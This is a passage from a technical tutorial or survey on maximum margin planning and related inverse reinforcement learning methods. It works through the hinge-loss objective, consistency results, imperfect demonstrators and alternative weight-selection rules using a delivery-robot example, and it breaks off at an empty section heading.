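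Giving a bad policy a large loss may change the learned weights less than the designer intends. For example, the robot could have a third feature, pedestrians struck, and a policy D with feature expectations (8, 2, 1). With equal required leads, the penalty for striking someone was equal to the reward for one parcel. If the designer gives D a loss of 20 and keeps the losses 1, 4 and 10 for the others, the shortest weights are about (5.8, 9.6, −12.4), so a strike cancels the reward for 2.15 parcels. Raising D's loss further moves this figure towards 2.5, but it never reaches it. This is because the expert also gives way more often than D, and the shortest weights spread the required lead over all the features on which the two policies differ. The designer can instead constrain the weights directly. For example, w₃ ≤ −100w₁ makes a strike cancel the reward for at least 100 parcels.

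### Planning with the loss added

The slack costs something, so at the solution each ζᵢ is exactly the amount by which its example falls short. Substituting that amount into the objective removes the inequalities:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ( max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢE )^q + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is the hinge-loss form, and λ now sets how strongly long weight vectors are penalized. The bracket can't be negative, because the maximum includes the expert's own policy, which has zero loss. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) points out that the bracket is also an upper bound on the loss of the policy the robot will follow, which is the best policy under w. That policy is worth at least as much as the expert's under w, so its value plus its loss, minus the expert's value, is at least its loss. Making the bracket small therefore limits how far the robot can stray from the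 demonstration, as measured by the loss.

The objective is convex but has kinks where the best policy changes, so ordinary gradient descent does not quite apply. Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, which takes the slope of any one of the pieces that meet at a kink. With q = 1 and every βᵢ equal to 1, each round has three steps:

1. For each example, add the loss to the current reward and find the best policy π* under the sum.
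2. Subtract the feature expectations of π* from the expert's, and average the differences over the examples.
3. Move w by a small step α in the direction of that average, and shrink w by the factor 1 − αλ.

The first step needs only a planner, and the learner can use the fastest one for the problem. Adding the loss makes the wrong choices look better than they are, which *Learning to Search* compares to a handicap during training. If the expert's path still scores best with this handicap, it will score best by a larger margin without it.

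In the robot example, the weights start at w = (0, 0), with a step of 0.1 and no shrinking. Each row of the table gives the value of each policy plus its loss, and the planner returns the policy with the largest total.

| Round | Weights | E | A + 1 | B + 4 | Z + 10 | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Z |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10 | Z |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.8) | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10 | B |
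| 4 | (1.6, 0.6) | 12.0 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 10 | A |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.8) | 12.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10 | A |

After one step, the weights (0.6, 0.4) are in the consistent set. The expert is worth 5.2 and A, its closest rival, is worth 5.0. A method that only required the expert to be optimal could stop there, but the loss requires a margin of 1 over A and the expert leads by only 0.2, so the updates continue. The correction for B in round 3 moves the weights to (1.6, 0.6), which is outside the consistent set because A is worth 12.4 and the expert 12.0. The correction for A in round 4 brings them back.

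After eleven steps, the weights are (1.8, 1.4) and every requirement holds. The expert leads A by 1.0, B by 4.4 and Z by 16.4. The weights point in the direction (9, 7), close to the quadratic programme's (5, 4). Without shrinking, the procedure stops at the first weights that satisfy the requirements, which may not be the shortest that do.

### Convergence and regret

Ratliff and colleagues give two results for when all the examples are available from the start. With a constant step α of at most 1/λ, the squared distance from the best weights is multiplied by at most 1 − αλ in each round until the weights are within √(αG²/λ) of the best ones, where G is an upper bound on the length of the subgradients. The weights may never get closer than that. With a step of r/t in round t, for a positive constant r, the weights converge to the best ones, but more slowly.

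The online case suits a robot that someone corrects as it works. The robot receives a planning problem, chooses a path under its current weights, and then sees the path it should have taken. Assume that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some single w* meets every requirement on all n problems with no slack. For a suitable λ, Ratliff and colleagues state that

total loss of the robot's paths ≤ ‖w*‖ × √(n(1 + ln n)).

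The average loss per problem therefore falls towards zero. It is at most 0.24‖w*‖ over 100 problems and 0.032‖w*‖ over 10,000. A larger margin lowers this bound, because the length of the shortest w* is 1 divided by the largest achievable ratio of lead to loss. Choosing the right λ requires knowing both n and that margin in advance. The paper omits the proof for lack of space. Substituting its choice of λ into the more general bound it prints first gives twice the bound above, but the extra factor doesn't change how the bound grows.

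The theorem depends on the loss adding up along the path. Ratliff and colleagues note that under a 0/1 loss, which is the same for every wrong path, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map. This is the near-copy problem again. The teacher's route would have to beat a path that differs from it in one cell by the same margin as a path that goes the wrong way entirely. That one cell would have to account for the whole margin, which requires a weight vector with a very large norm.

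Researchers are still studying how small a margin can get. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) considers a learner that infers the objective behind someone's solutions to optimization problems, and bounds the learner's mistakes and regret in terms of a margin. For general integer linear programmes, whose unknowns must be whole numbers, its lower bound on the margin is positive but exponentially small in the number of dimensions. With more structure, the bound is only polynomially small. A guarantee that depends on the margin can therefore be finite but very loose in large problems.

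### Roads, trees and laser maps

In the experiments, a planner learned to choose routes for outdoor robots. Each map was a grid with moves from each cell to its eight neighbours, and the planner was A*. A* requires positive costs (rewards with the sign reversed), so the learner also had to keep them above zero.

One set of maps came from a single satellite image. Ratliff and colleagues sorted its colours into five classes and added blurred copies, so that a cell's features also reflected what was nearby. They trained the system once on a single example path that followed a road, and once on a single path that kept to the trees as if to hide. In a region it had not seen, the system planned routes along the road after the first demonstration and under the trees after the second. Both runs used the same features, so the difference came from the demonstrations.

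The other set came from laser range readings taken by a helicopter, with features such as height, reflectance, colour and local shape. On regions held out from training, the learned routes often matched the teacher's closely. Where they differed, the learned routes still used roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues also tried two other ways of learning from a teacher on the laser data:

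- A next-action classifier looked at the features around the robot and predicted which neighbouring cell to enter. It used the same features as MMP plus the distance and direction to the goal, and it usually got 70% to 85% of the moves right. Its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would make twenty correct moves in a row only about 4% of the time.
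- A teacher marked regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the marks. The teacher knew how the planner worked, could retrain after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps that MMP produced. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planned routes were significantly worse than MMP's.

The hand-labelled comparison is more informative because the teacher had far more information than MMP and still did worse. People are apparently better at drawing a good route than at assigning penalties to the ground it crosses. But the comparison measured success by the loss on held-out routes, which MMP is trained to reduce. The rest of the evidence consists of pictures of example routes, without success rates over many regions.

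### Mimicry without a claim about the reward

According to Ratliff and colleagues, MMP aims to mimic the expert's behaviour rather than find the expert's reward, and it makes no assumption about whether the expert is maximizing any reward. They compare matching feature expectations to generative learning, which models how the data arose, and MMP to discriminative learning, which only has to produce the right output.

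This answers some of the criticism of margin methods. If the weights (5, 4) only have to reproduce the expert's routes, it doesn't matter that (4, 5) would produce them too. But Ratliff and colleagues also want the learner to plan on new maps, with new starts and goals. There the choice between the two matters, and the method depends on weights that Ratliff and colleagues make no claim about. Training on many maps reduces the problem, as the robot's demonstration at the second site did, but only for trade-offs that come up in training.

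### Learned features and learned costs

MMP's cost is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. Later in 2006, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, introduced MMPBoost, which learns additional features. Like MMP, it plans with the loss added. It then trains a classifier to distinguish cells on the planned path from cells on the teacher's path, applies the classifier to every cell of every map, and uses its output as a new feature. Repeating this builds a nonlinear cost out of simple classifiers.

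One experiment compared MMPBoost with linear MMP on a grey satellite image, with only five blurred copies of the image and a constant as additional features. Linear MMP assigned nearly every cell the same cost and planned almost straight paths. MMPBoost matched human routes well, and its first learned feature was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also outperformed linear MMP when the linear version had extra features that engineers had designed for such images.

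Another test used 301 short examples from several kilometres of driving, in which an experienced operator steered a large robot over rough ground. After a few rounds, MMPBoost had a lower average loss than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. However, it started from the engineers' feature maps, and the reported loss appears to be on the examples it learned from, which favours MMPBoost.

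*Learning to Search* replaced MMPBoost in 2009 with a simpler family of methods called LEARCH. LEARCH adjusts the logarithm of the cost and exponentiates it before planning, so costs are always positive and can vary by much larger factors. On another satellite image with only blurred grey features, linear MMP again planned nearly direct routes, while the exponentiated version learned the teacher's behaviour within six rounds.

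Linear MMP, like the other margin methods, depends on the features' units. One version of LEARCH also removes this dependence by multiplying each update by the inverse of a matrix that holds the products of the features along the two paths. If a designer multiplies a feature by c, its entry in the subgradient grows by a factor of c and its entry in the matrix by c², so the update to its weight is divided by c and the change in cost stays the same. The choice of loss still matters, because LEARCH also plans with the loss included.

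### From whole policies to single actions

MMP solves a planning problem for every example in every round. Structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning, or SCIRL (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*), avoids this by comparing actions instead of policies. It treats each state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label. The score of action a in state s is w·μE(s, a), where μE(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the features if the agent takes a in s and then follows the expert. The classifier looks for weights w that score the expert's action at least 1 higher than every other action, with slack, and these weights also define the learned reward.

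The classifier requires the same margin for every wrong action. The near-copy problem is less extreme here because each state has only a few actions and the classifier does not consider mixtures of them. However, an action that hardly changes the outcome still needs a margin of 1, and it can affect the weights as much as a disastrous one. Komanduru and Honorio's programme has the same weakness, since it also requires every action gap to be at least 1.

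Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is close to optimal under the learned reward if the classifier makes few mistakes and the estimates of μE(s, a) are accurate. If both are perfect, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, which rules out the zero reward. But the guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow. With γ = 0.9, a 1% classification error alone allows the expert to fall short of optimal by 1.8 times the largest reward, multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment. The highest possible return is 10 times the largest reward.

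Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane highway with 729 features. With about a hundred recorded expert moves, it did as well as Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had an exact model of the environment, and both came close to the expert. A run of SCIRL took about a hundredth as long as a run of the projection method. An ordinary classifier trained on 400 moves did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten.

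SCIRL needs to know what would have happened after actions the expert did not take, which recordings don't show. In the highway test, Klein and colleagues therefore assumed that a wrong action only delays the expert's behaviour by one step, so that μE(s, a) = γμE(s, a_E), where a_E is the expert's action. The required lead then becomes (1 − γ)w·μE(s, a_E) ≥ 1. This constraint doesn't depend on the other actions and only requires the expert's own future to be valuable, so it favours a reward that is high wherever the expert goes. This works on a highway, where a good driver is nearly always in good states, but it would also reward a delivery robot for passing a crowded school if the expert's only route went past it.

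Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, learned a score for each state-action pair directly, without features. The expert's action has to score higher than the others by a margin, as in SCIRL. A second term penalizes the size of the reward that the scores imply from one step to the next, on the assumption that the true reward is zero in most states. The penalty λ in Ng and Russell's programme rests on the same assumption.

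### The margin in deep Q-learning

The action margin then moved into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained such a network on recordings of people playing Atari games before letting it play. One of the quantities they minimized was

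J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where l is 0 for the expert's action and positive for any other. This has the same form as MMP's hinge loss, with actions in place of policies and Q in place of w·μ.

Here the margin term constrains the network's value estimates rather than helping to infer a reward, which the game's score already provides. The recordings contain few of the possible actions, so the network's estimates for the others are arbitrary, and ordinary Q-learning would copy the highest of these into its estimates for earlier states. The margin term pushes the estimate for every untried action below the estimate for the expert's action.

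The method did better than a strong version of deep Q-learning over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games, and deep Q-learning took 83 million steps on average to catch up. The method also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games. The two methods differed in six ways, including how they used the recordings later in training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the margin.

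*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the same term to train an agent whose reward was learned from people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it to a team of five drones.

### Loss-scaled margins in 2025 and 2026

Loss-scaled margins are still taught. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents MMP with a margin equal to a distance between the expert's policy and each alternative found so far. Oh's slides for a robot learning course, *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover the 2006 programme alongside maximum entropy methods, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the most widely used in the field.

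Recent research sometimes omits the loss. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, describes the maximum-margin method with a constant margin such as 1. It calls this number arbitrary because rescaling the weights changes it. A single constant is arbitrary in this sense, but the ratios between the losses of different policies are not. Those ratios moved the delivery robot's weights from (4, 5) to (5, 4). Also, no finite weights can satisfy a constant margin that must hold against every policy, including mixtures that almost copy the expert.

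## What the margin does with imperfect demonstrations

A demonstrator who makes mistakes violates the assumption that all the demonstrations are optimal. Maximum margin planning uses slack variables to tolerate these mistakes. How well this works depends on how often the demonstrator makes mistakes and how many kinds there are.

### Slips that look like indifference

Suppose the delivery robot's expert means to follow E every day but hurries on 40% of days, which is policy A. The recordings then average

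0.6 × (6, 4) + 0.4 × (7, 2) = (6.4, 3.2).

If this average is to be optimal, it must be worth at least as much as E and at least as much as A.

- Against E, the difference is (0.4, −0.8), so w₁ ≥ 2w₂.
- Against A, the difference is (−0.6, 1.2), so w₁ ≤ 2w₂.

Together these require w₁ = 2w₂, and the inequality against B rules out negative weights. The only nonzero direction left is (2, 1), which makes E and A both worth 16. The average of two values equals the larger one only if the values are equal, so the inequalities can hold only if the slips count as indifference between E and A, and a robot that optimizes these weights could hurry every day.

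The proportion of slips doesn't affect the weights, which are (2, 1) whether the expert hurries on one day in a hundred or on ninety-nine. Abbeel and Ng's matching methods do preserve the proportion, but they do so by copying the slips, so if the expert hurries on 40% of days, the robot does too.

### Slack and the majority

In maximum margin planning, each recorded day can be an example with its own slack. Let d be E's lead over A under w, and let the loss be 1 for any policy other than the one recorded that day. On a day when the expert followed E, the hinge loss is 1 − d, or zero once d passes 1. On a day when the expert followed A, it is 1 + d. For d between −1 and 1, the average is

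0.6(1 − d) + 0.4(1 + d) = 1 − 0.2d.

This falls until d = 1, where it reaches its minimum, because beyond that point the E days can't improve further and the A days keep getting worse. The programme would require the same gap if the expert never made a mistake. The penalty on long weight vectors doesn't change this gap as long as λ is at most 1.

Listing B and Z as alternatives that the expert never follows doesn't change this. For λ below about 0.17, the programme returns (0.67, 0.83), the same weights as for flawless demonstrations. Squaring the slack, which Ratliff and colleagues also allow, weakens the result. With only E and A, the minimum moves to d = 0.2, so E still wins but by less.

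### Three behaviours and no majority

Suppose the expert follows E on 40% of days, A on 30% and B on 30%, with all losses between different policies still equal to 1. E is the best single guess, since it is wrong on 60% of days, while A and B are each wrong on 70%. But the hinge loss has its minimum at w = 0.

To prove this, write V_E, V_A and V_B for the values of the three policies under some w. The hinge loss on each day is a maximum over policies, so it is at least as large as any weighted average of the terms inside the maximum. Choose these averages:

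- On E days, the loss is at least ½(1 + V_A − V_E) + ½(1 + V_B − V_E).
- On A days, it is at least ⅔(1 + V_E − V_A) + ⅓(1 + V_B − V_A).
- On B days, it is at least ⅔(1 + V_E − V_B) + ⅓(1 + V_A − V_B).

Adding the lines with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 cancels all the value differences. For example, the E days contribute 0.2(V_A − V_E) and the A days contribute 0.2(V_E − V_A). This leaves 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, so the average hinge loss is at least 1 for every w. At w = 0 every day's loss is exactly 1, and any other w adds a length penalty, so w = 0 is optimal. Squaring the slack doesn't change this, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average.

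Under w = 0, standing idle has the same reward as anything the expert did. The weights (0.67, 0.83) lead the robot to follow E, and their hinge loss is 0 on E days and 2 on other days, for an average of 1.2. The hinge loss therefore ranks these weights, which give the best guess, below w = 0, which gives no guess.

### When minimizing the hinge loss gives the right answer

Statisticians call a training loss consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data leads to the predictions with the lowest average error, as measured by the designer's loss. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, worked out what the designer's loss must look like for the hinge loss to be consistent. Their learner scores each possible output, and its hinge loss is the same as in maximum margin planning, with the scores in place of w·μ(π).

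With more than two outputs, the loss must be a distance, so the loss between two outputs is never more than the sum of their losses to a third. Any three outputs must also have a common meeting point, which may be one of the three. The loss between any two of them must equal the sum of their losses to that point. Equal losses fail this condition, because the loss between any two different outputs is 1, but the sum of their losses to a third is 2.

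The condition is necessary, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether it is also sufficient. They do prove that losses defined as distances along a tree, a network without loops, are always good enough. The simplest tree is a line. In the robot example, A gives way to 2 pedestrians, E to 4 and B to 6, so a designer could set the loss between two policies to half the difference in these counts. A and B are then each at distance 1 from E and at distance 2 from each other. With the same 40/30/30 split over the three policies, the minimum moves from w = 0 to (0.67, 0.83), where E leads both others by 1.

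Consistency guarantees the best prediction under the designer's loss, which may not be what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the split is 10% E, 45% A and 45% B. Under the loss along the line, E has an average error of 0.9 and A and B each have 1.0, so E is the best prediction. If the recordings came from two people, one who hurries and one who gives way too often, the robot would learn a compromise that both of them nearly always avoid.

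Losses that fail the condition are common in planning. The number of states in which two policies choose differently is a loss that fails it whenever some state offers more than two actions. The simplest loss in maximum margin planning is the number of cells off the demonstrated path, which is the same between any two of three equally long streets that share no cells. If those streets are the only routes and the demonstrator takes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the learner will assign the same value to all three.

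When all errors have equal loss, the hinge loss is consistent if one output has a probability of at least one half, a result Nowak-Vila and colleagues credit to Liu's *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (2007). They extend it to every loss that is a distance. But one output rarely has that much probability when the outputs are whole paths or sentences. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, points out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so the input almost never comes close to determining the output.

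The max-min margin repairs the hinge loss by changing what the expert has to beat. The hinge loss looks for the single policy with the largest value plus loss. The max-min version looks for a mixture of policies, and adds to its value only the average loss that the best single guess would suffer against it. With equal losses and the 40/30/30 split, the max-min loss is 0.6 when E leads A and B by 1 and at least 0.67 at w = 0, so minimizing it favors E. The algorithm takes essentially as much computation as the standard ones, but with only two outputs the method no longer reduces to the support vector machine.

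Mao, Mohri and Zhong conclude in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* that no loss in a broad family built on a maximum over wrong outputs is consistent when there are more than two outputs. This doesn't contradict the result for trees, because they require a training loss to work for every loss a designer might choose, including equal losses. They replace the maximum with a sum over outputs. If a learner can represent any scores and gets within ε of the lowest possible training loss for their logistic version, its average error is within 2√ε of the lowest possible.

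### Ziebart and colleagues' objection

Ziebart and colleagues raised a related objection to maximum margin planning in 2008. They wrote that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and significantly better than any alternative. They expected this to happen often, because people behave imperfectly and a planner's model may leave out part of what they respond to.

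The expert who hurries on 40% of days is in exactly this situation. No weights make that mixture clearly better than E, and only one direction makes it optimal at all. Maximum margin planning still returns an answer because it has slack, and with a 60% majority that answer is as good as if the expert had never hurried. The objection holds when the expert has no majority behaviour, because the answer can then be w = 0.

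Even a large majority may not be enough when there are few features. Suppose the expert follows E on 85% of days and on the other 15% the robot is out of order, so that the recordings show it standing idle. All losses are again 1. Under any weights, E's lead over Z equals 14/3 of its lead over A plus 8/3 of its lead over B. If E leads both A and B by at least m, it therefore leads Z by at least 7.33m. Such a lead lowers the hinge loss on E days by at most m, but it raises the loss on idle days by at least 7.33m. The net change is at least

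−0.85m + 0.15 × 7.33m = 0.25m,

so no weights that prefer E do better than w = 0, which is in fact the minimum. The collapse begins when idle days pass 12%. The majority theorem doesn't prevent it, because that theorem lets the learner score each policy freely and so give E a lead of only 1 over Z. Two weights can't do that while keeping E ahead of A and B. One of Liu's proposed repairs, a hinge loss that stops growing beyond some point, would limit the damage from idle days, although the objective would no longer be convex.

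Slack also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices whose reasons are missing from the features. If the expert hurries only when it rains, and the state doesn't record rain, the days the expert hurries are not mistakes. The programme still accounts for them with slack, and the robot will move slowly in the rain.

Ziebart and colleagues compared their method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with maximum margin planning on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, each method predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

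| Method | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning improved on the fastest route by less than half as much as maximum entropy did. This result fits the objection, which describes demonstrators like these 25 drivers with different habits. But the researchers didn't vary how imperfect the drivers were, and the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the drivers' mistakes.

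### What a gap buys when data are finite

The weights (2, 1) inferred from the expert who hurries on 40% of days are also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the recorded average were (6.35, 3.15) instead of (6.4, 3.2), only w = 0 would satisfy the inequalities. If it were (6.45, 3.25), every direction between (5, 3) and (25, 11) would satisfy them.

Komanduru and Honorio describe the same fragility when the errors are in the transition probabilities. Each action gap is the dot product of the reward vector R and a vector that depends only on the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. If the origin is inside the convex hull of these vectors, only the zero reward makes the expert optimal. If it is outside, some reward makes every gap strictly positive. If it is on the boundary, some nonzero rewards make the expert optimal, but each leaves at least one gap at zero, and an arbitrarily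 small error in the estimated probabilities can move the origin inside or outside the hull.

A strict gap protects against this. Let β again be the smallest gap under the best reward of total size 1. For their programme, Komanduru and Honorio prove that

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ)

samples are enough for the expert's policy to be optimal under the true probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of states, k the number of actions and d the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The number α is a lower limit on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start.

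The number of states and actions has little effect on the required number of samples because it appears inside a logarithm, but the other terms make the requirement very large. For the five-state environments in the experiment, with δ = 0.05 and α at its largest possible value of 1/5, the formula gives about 700 million samples. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 would multiply that by about 70,000 even if β stayed the same.

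A learner can't compute β without the true probabilities, but it can check its answer afterwards. If each entry of the estimated vectors is within ε of the truth, each gap is off by at most ε‖R‖₁. The programme keeps the estimated gaps at 1 or more, so the true gaps can't be negative as long as ‖R‖₁ is at most 1/ε. On the strip of three squares, the programme's rewards have ‖R‖₁ = 1.5, so the true gaps can't be negative for errors of up to 2/3.

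The seven-state experiment also included Syed and colleagues' multiplicative-weights method and two Bayesian methods, all of which did much worse than the programme. The test favoured the programme, though, because methods for noisy experts are not designed to make the expert exactly optimal.

All of this concerns errors in the learner's model of the environment. The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is known and optimal, so it does not protect against the expert's mistakes. A learner that gave the programme the expert's most frequent action in each state would again be relying on the expert to choose the optimal action most often.

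### Learning from demonstrators who all fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared shortfall, an upper limit on how far that person's value falls below the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. An ordinary consistent set is the special case of one demonstrator with a limit of zero.

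In the robot example, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, the method can learn from two imperfect demonstrators. One follows E on 60% of days and A on the rest, as before. The other follows E on 60% of days and B on the rest, which averages (4.4, 4.8). If the intended weights are in the direction (4, 3), their true shortfalls are 0.11 and 0.57.

| Demonstrators | Declared shortfalls | Directions that remain |
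|---|---|---|
| E and A | 0 | (2, 1) only |
| E and A | 0.2 | (1, 1) to (7, 2) |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.6 | (1, 1) to (7, 5) |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.5 | (1, 1) to (13, 11) |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.3 | none |

With one demonstrator and a limit of 0.2, the range includes the intended weights, but also weights under which hurrying is best. Adding the second demonstrator rules out the latter, and E is the best policy under every remaining reward, although neither person followed it reliably. The limits in the last two rows are wrong. With 0.5 instead of 0.6, the range excludes the intended direction (4, 3), and the learner has no sign of the error. Only the larger error of 0.3 leaves an empty set, which the learner would detect.

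Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, provided the limits are correct. They also show that the best policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward if either of two conditions holds. Either some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal, or the demonstrators behave differently enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. For example, rewards that favour hurrying violate the limit of the robot's second demonstrator. Poiani and colleagues had earlier used suboptimal demonstrators to narrow the set, but they assumed that an optimal demonstrator was also present.

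One experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with twenty portals, where each demonstrator knew the right use of only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. A maximum entropy method stayed near 0.55 throughout, because it fitted a reward to the combined behaviour of demonstrators who were mostly wrong. A second experiment trained a small language model to call arithmetic tools, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. Neither experiment included a margin method, so they don't show how well slack would have worked on the same data.

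Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not be available. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data.

From the set, their method also has to pick one reward, and it picks the one under which the demonstrators' average beats a much worse baseline policy by the largest margin. With the idle policy Z as the baseline, this gives (7, 5), at one end of the range, and the robot delivers the extra parcel at the second site. A baseline as close to the demonstrators as A would give (1, 1), at the other end, and leave the robot indifferent.

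## Other rules for choosing among the same weights

Kim and colleagues' method returns a reward that depends on the baseline, because a margin is a lead over particular alternatives. Several other rules use only the shape of the consistent set, so they return the same weights however the designer lists the alternatives. In the delivery robot example, the set runs from the direction (2, 1), where the expert ties with policy A, which hurries, to (1, 2), where the expert ties with policy B, which yields too often.

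### Farthest from the edges

Inverse optimization is a neighbouring field concerned with inferring what people are optimizing from the solutions they choose, such as the routes of experienced delivery drivers. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) proposed a rule for that field called the incenter, which picks the direction in the consistent set with the largest angle to its nearest edge.

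For a w of length 1, the sine of the angle between w and the edge set by policy π is the expert's lead over π divided by the distance between their feature expectations. The learner can therefore find the incenter by maximizing r subject to

w·(μE − μ(π)) ≥ r × ‖μE − μ(π)‖₂ for every alternative π, with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

This is the loss-scaled margin of maximum margin planning, with distance in feature space as the loss. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove the equivalence for costs rather than rewards, so their signs are reversed. They also note that if the loss counts the components in which two solutions differ, the version with slack is maximum margin planning itself.

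In the robot example, the losses are 2.24 for A, 4.47 for B and 7.21 for the idle policy Z. The shortest weights that put the expert ahead of each policy by at least its loss are (2.24, 2.24), in the direction (1, 1). This direction is 18° from both edges, while the margin rule's (4, 5) is only 12° from B's edge. At the second site, a robot with weights (2.24, 2.24) is indifferent between the extra parcel (P) and giving way (Q).

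The incenter tolerates the largest errors in the demonstrations. If we scale each difference vector μE − μ(π) to length 1, a recording error of length 0.32 could make the expert tie with an alternative under (1, 1). Under (4, 5), an error of 0.21 would be enough.

Unlike the margin rule's weights of (4, 5), the incenter depends on the features' units, because stretching one axis changes angles. If the designer records pedestrians as seconds of waiting, at five seconds each, the incenter becomes (1, 1.22) per pedestrian and the robot chooses Q. If the designer counts pedestrians in tens, the incenter becomes (1, 0.80) per pedestrian and the robot chooses P.

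The feature-distance loss also makes the incenter harder to use for planning. Maximum margin planning can use an ordinary planner because its loss is a sum over the steps of a route, but distance is not. A robot that follows A on half the days and B on the others has feature expectations (4.5, 4), at a distance of 1.5 from the expert, although the distances of A and B average 3.35. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' programme is easy to solve when the designer can list every alternative, but listing every policy is rarely possible.

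One way around this is to use Ng and Russell's inequalities, which compare single actions. The strip of three squares gives only three of these inequalities. The incenter of the region they define gives the depot, street and customer's door rewards in the proportions −0.73, −0.27 and 1. The street gets a mild penalty, which Ng and Russell's programme could not return.

### The smallest worst-case loss

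A designer may care less about errors in the recordings than about how much performance the wrong weights could lose at a new site. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, found the rule that minimizes this potential loss when nothing is known about the new site.

Suppose the robot plans with weights w, and the intended weights w* have length 1 and make an angle θ with w. At the new site, let d be the feature expectations of the expert's preferred option minus those of the robot's choice. The robot preferred its own choice, so w·d ≤ 0. The loss to the expert is w*·d. If d has length at most 1, the largest possible loss is sin θ when θ is at most 90°, reached with d perpendicular to w, and 1 when θ is larger.

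A learner that chooses w does worst when the intended weights are those at the largest angle from w. It should therefore choose the circumcenter, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any member of the consistent set. Besbes and colleagues prove that no other way of using the same demonstrations has a better worst-case guarantee.

For the robot, the circumcenter is also (1, 1). Its largest angle is 18.4°, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.32 for options up to 1 apart, compared with 0.42 for the margin rule's (4, 5). The options at the second site are √2 apart, which raises the circumcenter's limit to 0.45. The robot's loss equals this limit if it breaks the tie by choosing Q and the intended weights point along (2, 1).

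The circumcenter is much harder to compute than the incenter. To find how far w is from the edges, the learner does one calculation per inequality. To find the member farthest from w, it has to consider the corners of the set, and there can be far more corners than inequalities. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and more than a million corners. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that finding the farthest member is as hard as maximizing a quadratic function over a flat-sided region, which no known method does quickly in every large case. They add that the circumcenter is undefined when no weights fit all the demonstrations, whereas the incenter can still be computed if the inequalities are given slack.

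Besbes and colleagues also found that the rule can fail when the robot faces one problem after another and sees the expert's choice after each. A robot that plans with the current circumcenter every time can keep making bad choices while learning almost nothing new from the expert's corrections. They fix this by replacing the consistent set with a simpler cone that contains it and has an elliptical cross-section, so that the robot always learns something from a bad mistake. The total loss over T problems then grows in proportion to ln T, where earlier methods guaranteed growth in proportion to √T. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 doubles ln T but multiplies √T by ten. The result assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

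### The average of the set

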